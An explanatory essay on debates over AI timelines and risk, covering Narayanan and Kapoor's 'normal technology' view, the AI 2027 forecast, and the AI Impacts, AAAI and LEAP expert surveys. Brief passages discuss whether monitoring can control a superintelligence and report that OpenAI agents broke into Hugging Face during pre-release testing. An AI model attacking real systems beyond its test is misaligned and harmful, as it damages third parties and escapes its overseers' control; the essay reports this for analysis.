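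Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond people at most real tasks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie exactly at the human level, since people in every field keep breaking records. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability isn't fixed either, because people get better tools, including AI. That is true, but it makes their prediction hard to refute, because if AI became superb at forecasting, the human teams would use it too.

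The dispute over safety follows from this. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI through monitoring and auditing without much difficulty, even if it doesn't share human values. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people never intended, a speculative risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for systems about as capable as people, but compares using them on a superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. It also notes that in early March 2020 some people thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. One neglected warning that came true doesn't show how often such warnings do, and the AI Futures Project partly acknowledges this by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which was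 a false alarm.

Its last argument applies even if transformative AI is 50 years away. People alive today would then leave the problem to their children, and earlier generations who put off dealing with climate change or public debt are not well regarded for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they thought the two sides would talk past each other, but they explained why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement. They argue that an AI can improve its own design, but many of the limits on its power lie outside it, in laws, customers and the time that real experiments take. Yet they concede in a footnote that their thesis "might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The first two steps of *AI 2027* are therefore relevant to their view.

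The two sides have stayed friendly. The AI Futures Project calls the other side 75% allies, and in November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). It supports transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI, and opposes unmonitored AI self-improvement and letting AI run critical systems alone.

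### What would tell the two views apart

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue from April 2025, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to name observations that would change their minds. Cotra fears that labs will put nearly all their effort into AI research and neglect products, so that the outside world sees little until very capable systems arrive. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he expects AI to learn much of what it needs from real use.

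Narayanan and Cotra also found that they were asking about different events. Narayanan was thinking about when AI will have taken over nearly all work, which depends on how soon the most conservative professions adopt it. Cotra wanted to know when the first disastrous use might come, and neither regulation nor customers' preferences will slow down people who use AI illegally.

Most of the tests in the dialogue are about how soon AI will affect the outside world. The two on hacking and smallpox concern when AI would be dangerous enough to justify slowing down.

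| Observation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies let AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums | Partly: AI leads much of the research at one lab |
| A general assistant handles email and books flights well enough that Narayanan would want to use it | Not clearly |
| An agent shops or plans a wedding reliably, even if slowly and at great cost | Not clearly |
| Training on games and simulations carries over to messy real tasks | Disputed |
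| A lab develops a real-world skill, such as driving, with little or no real-world practice | Arguably, for hacking |
| AI becomes fluent in an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook | Unconfirmed |
| As AI improves, hackers gain more from it than defenders do | Unclear |
| A controlled trial finds that AI can talk high school students through making smallpox | Unconfirmed |

The evidence is clearest for the first observation, which Narayanan said would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This is the company's own figure, and it covers less than Cotra described because it doesn't show Claude managing sales staff or the budget. But research is the only activity that labs must hand over in the *AI 2027*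 scenario.

Cotra thought outsiders probably wouldn't get a good view of how labs use AI internally. But METR's three months inside Anthropic came surprisingly close to what she wanted, despite redactions.

The evidence on assistants is mixed. The best models fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks, but booking a flight is much easier. Narayanan cares most about reliability, because a shopping agent's mistakes cost money, while a bad paragraph in a draft does almost no harm.

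Hacking is the closest AI has come to developing a skill in the lab. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's agents could attack a real company before their release. But hacking is unusually easy to practice on a computer, so success at it is weak evidence that AI can handle tasks like planning weddings. It is also unclear whether attackers now have the advantage, since defenders can use AI to scan for weaknesses too. Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the Pentagon's research agency ran until 2016.

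The smallpox trial is a useful test because it is tied to a policy decision. Narayanan, a leading opponent of drastic measures, would rather tighten controls on the materials a bioterrorist needs, but he said some kind of pause could be warranted if the evidence were compelling and people couldn't get the same help from freely available models.

### How positions moved in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization, STABL, on November 10. They expect AI's capabilities "to continue improving quickly" and plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said a year earlier was nowhere close and not central to their argument. They still argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will.

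STABL's founders place themselves on a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Some people expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The founders attribute this view to many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Others treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. STABL takes both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials, so the founders want to know whether trials can become faster without becoming less safe.

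Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI mostly proves things and has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want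 to understand why something is true, while an AI lab mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can find out by running it.

Kapoor and his colleagues also see AI improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended work, a gap they call a "growing chasm." They disagree with Patel about which kind of task AI research is. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Patel could answer that a lab needs better models, not publishable papers, and that reviewers also reject many papers written by people.

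Cindy Wu made a better objection to Patel, arguing that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of progress in the first phase of training between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and the use of computer-generated text, which AI researchers can handle without expertise in other fields. This supports his claim that AI could take over much of the job. But the newest models still did poorly when METR had them design tests, and Wu had called choosing what to measure the hard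 part.

Patel says present AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. His forecast depends on AI research speeding up so much that one year brings as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on November 27, he gives a 10 to 20% chance that within three years better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, will set off an explosion in AI's abilities. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at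 roughly human speed.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than they sound. Erdil agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a serious plan, and even 2040 is soon enough that a child born in 2026 will still be at school. Most people would not board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, so even a small risk can justify preparing. A government could reasonably treat the two forecasts alike when deciding whether to prepare, but not when deciding whether to order an expensive pause.

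### Two premises, not one

How fast AI improves and how fast it changes society are separate premises. Kapoor and his colleagues accept the assumption of rapid progress but reject the prediction of rapid social change, so people who cite them as evidence that AI is stalling have misread them. It is also coherent to expect rapid social change without rapid progress. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies could still spend years working out how to use the models they have, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that even the effects of existing capabilities over the next three to five years were "anyone's guess".

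The premises stay separate only if AI affects the world through the people who adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its benefits and risks arise when someone deploys it, not during development. The attack on Hugging Face is an awkward case for this view because it came out of a test. They could fairly reply that running an agent with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But then some of the most important deployments take place inside labs, where hospitals' caution and slow-moving laws offer little protection. On that point, Cotra's worry looks better founded than it did in April 2025.

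### The case for skeptics

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argues that people in the safety debate have trouble hearing those who doubt its premises. He compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service of someone else's faith, though he describes the participants as well-meaning experts. He says that people who raise doubts in policy meetings first apologize for sounding like skeptics, and that those who insist AGI is implausible come across as bringing politics into a technical discussion.

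He argues that this has drawbacks. People who expect AGI shaped much of the vocabulary of AI policy, and a warning that AGI might control society can distract from whether AI companies will. He prefers the example of the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose design advanced faster than its safety and which led to changes in how companies built cars. He worries most that officials who keep hearing that AI is six to ten years from superhuman ability may conclude that today's systems are already reliable enough for jobs they can't do.

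That danger is real, but belief in AGI doesn't always lead people to trust AI. *AI 2027* forecasts far more capable AI than most people expect, and favors giving it less power. A salesperson with no opinion about superintelligence can do more than such a forecast to put a faulty system in a welfare office.

Salvaggio was also too dismissive of progress. He wrote that apparent improvements were often design tricks that make a chatbot seem more trustworthy, but a design trick can't solve a Millennium Prize problem. By 2026 he too was writing that AI was advancing. His case for including skeptics still holds, because they are useful even when they are wrong about the trend. Someone who expects an agent's research paper to be bad will probably read it more carefully than someone who expects it to be brilliant.

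## Two surveys of AI researchers

Eryk Salvaggio wants more skeptics in the debate about AI safety. Surveys can show how many skeptics there are among the people who build and study AI, most of whom never speak to a politician or a journalist. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked thousands of researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a smaller survey in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The AI Impacts results are weak support for the claim that experts expect powerful AI soon, as are the AAAI results for the claim that they don't. Both surveys are also old by the standards of the field.

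### How AI Impacts ran its survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article from October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They got answers from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks. In a pilot, they offered one small group $50 and another nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50.

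Software assigned each respondent a random selection of the questions, and often a random version of the same question. If two large, randomly chosen groups give very different answers to two versions, the wording is the likely cause. A change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content is called a *framing effect*.

Questions about dates came in two versions. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of some achievement to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

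To turn these into one forecast, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time. It used gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for how far the curve stretches into the future. It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

Suppose there are only three respondents. Ana sees a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly, but one comes close to Ana's, giving 10%, 50% and 88% for those years. Ben's dates are three times as far away as Ana's (15, 60 and 150 years) and Cleo's are ten times as far away (50, 200 and 500), so the same curve fits their answers when stretched by those factors.

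| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 6% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 15% | 3% | 23% |
| 56 | 92% | 47% | 12% | 50% |

The group's 50% date is 56 years away, while the average of the three people's own 50% dates would be 93 years. Averaging dates would not work in the real survey because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on AI Impacts' website, reports that when people were asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every job, their average answer was about 784,000 years.

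The example also shows a weakness of averaging probabilities. The group's average reaches 10% after 10 years, mostly because of Ana, while Ben and Cleo think the chance by then is far lower. A minority who expect AI very soon can therefore make a group's 10% date earlier, and a minority who expect it very late can make its 80% or 90% date later.

### The dates

AI Impacts asked about two very similar achievements. *High-level machine intelligence* means that machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also concern feasibility rather than adoption, so someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that society will take decades to absorb AI could still give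 an early date.

The table shows when the averaged forecast reached 50% in each published survey.

| Achievement | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037.

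The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second shift is more trustworthy than either date alone, because AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it invited researchers from only two of the six venues it used in 2023, but in 2023 the researchers from those two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

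However, AI Impacts had also asked about 18 narrower tasks in 2016, and by 2023 the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later.

### Why similar questions got such different dates

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people can would also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later, a gap more than five times as large as the shift after ChatGPT. AI Impacts asked different people about tasks and occupations, so no individual contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are very unlikely to have held such different views beforehand.

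Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. People asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher could be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it.

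The sequence of jobs is probably the more important difference. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace surgeons for 60 years can't sensibly say that they will replace everyone in 25. Someone asked about "every task" can answer without thinking of the hardest one. If this is right, the later dates came from people who had thought in more detail, which is a reason to take those dates seriously. But thinking of one hard-to-automate job after another can also make people too pessimistic. AI Impacts could learn more by giving some people the same list of jobs before asking about tasks.

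Answers also depended on whether the survey gave respondents fixed years or fixed probabilities. The 50% date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 17 years away among respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away among those given fixed years. The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same pattern. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but when they were asked for the chance within 40 years, the median was also 50%.

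The wording of each version may influence the answer. Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year, while a person asked for a probability for the next ten years can easily enter a small number. Whatever the reason, many respondents evidently had no settled date in mind before AI Impacts asked for one.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski first replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points. Some of the gamma curves had fit very poorly. For example, one person gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the gamma curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Most fits were acceptable, though, and the flexible curves barely changed the group's forecast.

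Two other changes made a large difference. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the average, and combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and moderate confidence that combining the two sets of answers is an improvement.

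One argument for combining the two sets of answers is that people tend to quote only the earlier date. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, 2047, and one also gave the date for occupations, 2116, which came from a nearly identical question. Still, there is no particular reason to think the combined date, 2073, is closer to the truth than either of the others.

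Adamczewski's most useful change was to show how much respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Part of this spread comes from how the question was worded, but respondents disagreed widely even when they answered the same version. A government that planned around the middle of this range would be following a view few of the experts held.

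### The answers about extinction

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one, they supposed that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other, which had three versions, was about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

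| What respondents had to estimate | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines outperform people at every task | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median chance given for extinction from loss of control is higher than the median for extinction from AI in general. This seems inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. But people tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people choose 10%. The shares who said 10% or more differ by four percentage points, which could easily be chance.

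Each of these figures covers other outcomes as well as literal extinction. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 31, 2025 defense of the survey, that it is unclear how much of the probability people meant for extinction and how much for permanent disempowerment or other disasters. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind.

Overall, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should advance over the next five years. About 35% preferred slower progress, 39% preferred faster progress and 27% liked the current speed. On safety research, 70% wanted society to prioritize it more.

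Researchers did not become more afraid of extremely bad outcomes as they came to expect powerful AI sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability they gave to such an outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. If their fear depended mainly on how soon they expected powerful AI, it should have grown.

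### Who answered, and who didn't

A response rate of 15% leaves plenty of room for bias. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

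AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. That is true, but it doesn't cover people who never opened the email. The FAQ has some indirect evidence about them. Women were only about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they expected powerful AI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction, so correcting for their absence would make the results more alarming.

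The best evidence that activists didn't produce the headline figure is that the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times. But this also makes the figure less convincing as expert opinion. These respondents may be representative of AI researchers, but there is little reason to trust their answers to a question they have hardly thought about.

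Even if every researcher who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, about 1,000 people would still have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. That is nearly 6% of everyone AI Impacts reached, all of whom had recently published at a leading venue. It is too few to call the fear typical, but enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. Grace cites that claim as one reason for doing the survey.

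### Complaints about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what abilities it would need.

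Dietterich is right about the question on long-run outcomes. The answers to it are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities that assume something else happens first. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall chance of disaster from them at 2.5%. But the three versions of the extinction question don't require this assumption, and the answers to them were similar or higher.

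Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. If people don't have to say how a disaster would happen, they may not notice that they can't think of a way. But describing one scenario in detail could make it seem more likely than it is, so a more specific question wouldn't necessarily get a better answer.

Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a longtime supporter of work on existential risk from AI. Grace answers that funding for this kind of research has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please donors. But people can write slanted questions without meaning to, because they ask about what interests them. A better defense is that AI Impacts published its questions and anonymized data, so people who suspect a slant can look for it.

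### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often predicted badly. They also mention an experiment by other researchers with college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

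Grace doubts that this means the survey's 5% is really a tiny number. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. These are good arguments that people didn't mistakenly round up a tiny number, but the large framing effects on dates suggest that many had no stable number to report.

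Dietterich thinks research on each risk and benefit would be more useful than guesses. Grace agrees that the answers are rough, but argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because they assume something about a technology's future whether they regulate it or leave it alone. That is a reason to collect experts' guesses, but not to base policy on the difference between 2047 and 2060. The accuracy of earlier forecasts is a better guide to how far to trust these guesses.

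### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon. Three months later, the FAQ still described them as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has more recent forecasts, from a panel that answers questions repeatedly.

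A team at University College London also surveyed AI researchers in summer 2024, and got more responses than AI Impacts had in 2023. The team invited 99,516 authors of recent papers and deliberately avoided asking for predictions. Its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came out in March 2025. A year later, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers about risks and worries from 4,260 responses. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' FAQ puts the rate at 4%, which counts only the responses analyzed.

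Only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. More named malicious use (11%), accidental or inappropriate misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", not a potential superintelligence.

The 3% figure doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, for the same reason that the 56% and 1% in the midterm polls could both be right. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry more about criminals who are using it now. The 3% figure also doesn't show what the other 97% believe about superintelligence. Both surveys found concern about misinformation. It came near the top of the list in O'Donovan's, and 86% of AI Impacts' respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

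O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts did, reveals very little about their diversity and uncertainty. That seems wrong, since the enormous spread of answers is one of the clearest results of the AI Impacts survey. The O'Donovan survey is better at showing which problems researchers think of unprompted.

### AAAI's question about scaling

AAAI's survey was part of a report on the future of the field, which 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They wanted the opinion of AAAI's whole community, and 475 people responded, a sixth as many as answered AI Impacts' survey. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

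Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. AAAI warns about self-selection for the latter topic. So the percentages for a topic describe the people who cared enough about it to answer, not necessarily all 475 respondents.

In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling up means using the same methods with more computing power and data. In answer to another question, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. That preference is about what researchers should do, and someone could hold it because they thought AGI was close.

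The question about scaling gave no date, so someone who thinks scaling will work might expect it to take fifty years, and someone who thinks it will fail might expect a better method next year. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035, which most people would call unlikely, and a 50% chance that, if scaling falls short, somebody will supply the missing idea by then. The total chance is 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. This researcher would belong to the 76% and would also think that AGI within about ten years was more likely than not.

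Many respondents seem to have had other methods in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Gizmodo's headline, "AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI", is therefore fairly accurate, since it leaves open the possibility that another path could work.

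Researchers who doubt scaling can also fear what AI may become. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who served on AAAI's panel, thought the vast investment in scaling was misplaced. Russell has also warned for years that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of its survey respondents about that warning, and 54% of them called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

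It is hard to say whether later events proved the 76% right, because the question didn't define "current approaches". OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, while the panel was at work, and respondents could have disagreed about whether these were a current approach or a new idea. If they were a new idea, the 76% may have been right that scaling wasn't enough, even though progress on Epoch AI's index sped up.

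## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts has repeated its survey over the years, but mostly with different people, so it is hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people about once a month. It began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. The typical panelist expects AI to matter a great deal, but to advance much more slowly than the heads of AI labs predict. The institute initially misstated what one of the panel's best-known results meant.

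### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It found computer scientists through citations and top-rated conference papers, and economists through publications and conferences on AI. It looked for industry staff who had worked on leading models or for well-funded AI companies, and for policy researchers at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and others whom invitees recommended. In the first three surveys, or *waves*, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

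The panel is a broader group than the published AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed, but only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's main lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those first invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those first invited. The institute gives more weight to the underrepresented groups, and Murphy and colleagues found that this hardly changed the results. Weighting can correct for traits the institute recorded, such as age and employer, but not for unrecorded traits that made some people more likely to join.

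The panel has two comparison groups. One consists of 60 *superforecasters*, people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The other consists of 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The superforecasters usually aren't experts on AI, and most of the experts have no comparable forecasting record. The experts and superforecasters largely agreed on most questions, though the experts expected slightly more progress. Their agreement is some reassurance that the experts' views don't come only from their closeness to the subject.

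Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute offers prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey, while the median superforecaster, who was paid half as much, spent 90. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves, which let the institute examine why they disagreed as well as how much.

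On many questions, panelists also give a low and a high estimate. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The typical expert's range was 9% to 28%, and the middle half of the experts' best guesses fell between 9% and 30%. Across all such questions, about half of the variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and half from disagreement with one another. Little of that disagreement was between professions. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar answers as groups, which gives little support to the common idea that economists doubt AI while engineers believe in it.

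### Three versions of 2030

In the first wave, the institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. These are some of their features:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs that take up to five days | No freelance engineer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | AI runs labs with human assistants and makes rapid improvements | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
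| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-worthy novels |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis can also go off-road, and are far safer than people |
| Housework | Robots slowly load dishwashers in some homes | Robots do it as fast as most people in any American home | Robots also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |

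The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI's cost and reliability roughly match those of a human professional in 2025. This separates the pace of progress from the pace of adoption, a distinction that Narayanan, a co-author of the LEAP paper, had long argued for.

The drawback is that each scenario combines abilities that may not arrive together. By autumn 2026, AI had gone far beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, but that is little evidence of progress on household chores such as loading a dishwasher. The institute acknowledged that progress might be uneven and asked for the best overall match.

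Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, and that panelists who expected less had no other option to choose. Murphy and colleagues instead describe that scenario as a plateau close to the abilities of 2025. In a comment, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That now looks far too low for software and research. It is easier to defend for robots, since the median forecast on the site Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. However likely the slow scenario is, a panelist who expected no progress would have given the same answer as one who expected that scenario in every detail.

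### What the 23% meant

The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, when it plans to put that question to them. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but a predicted share of the panel is different from a probability. For example, a pollster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be almost certain that the candidate will win.

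Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it could matter. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. With assumptions like titotal's about how well the panel will judge, the same belief leads to different answers:

| What the expert estimates | What the expert expects of the panel | Answer |
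|---|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | Nothing | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | A 90% chance of this if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% |
| The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" | 85% of them if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 35% |

The last answer is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by probability: 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. This is the best answer if the institute penalizes forecasters by the square of their error, as titotal reports it does. If the penalty were proportional to the error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely share.

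Inferring an expert's own probability of rapid progress from their answer is more troubling. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would put that probability at only about 5%. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could also answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to disagree. The answer equals the expert's own probability if they think the whole panel will agree and be right, which would be unusual for a panel on AI.

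Nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it about the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he misread it. The institute described the question one way in the paper's main text and another way in a footnote, and neither description matched the wording in the survey. The panelists' written reasons might show which question many of them had in mind.

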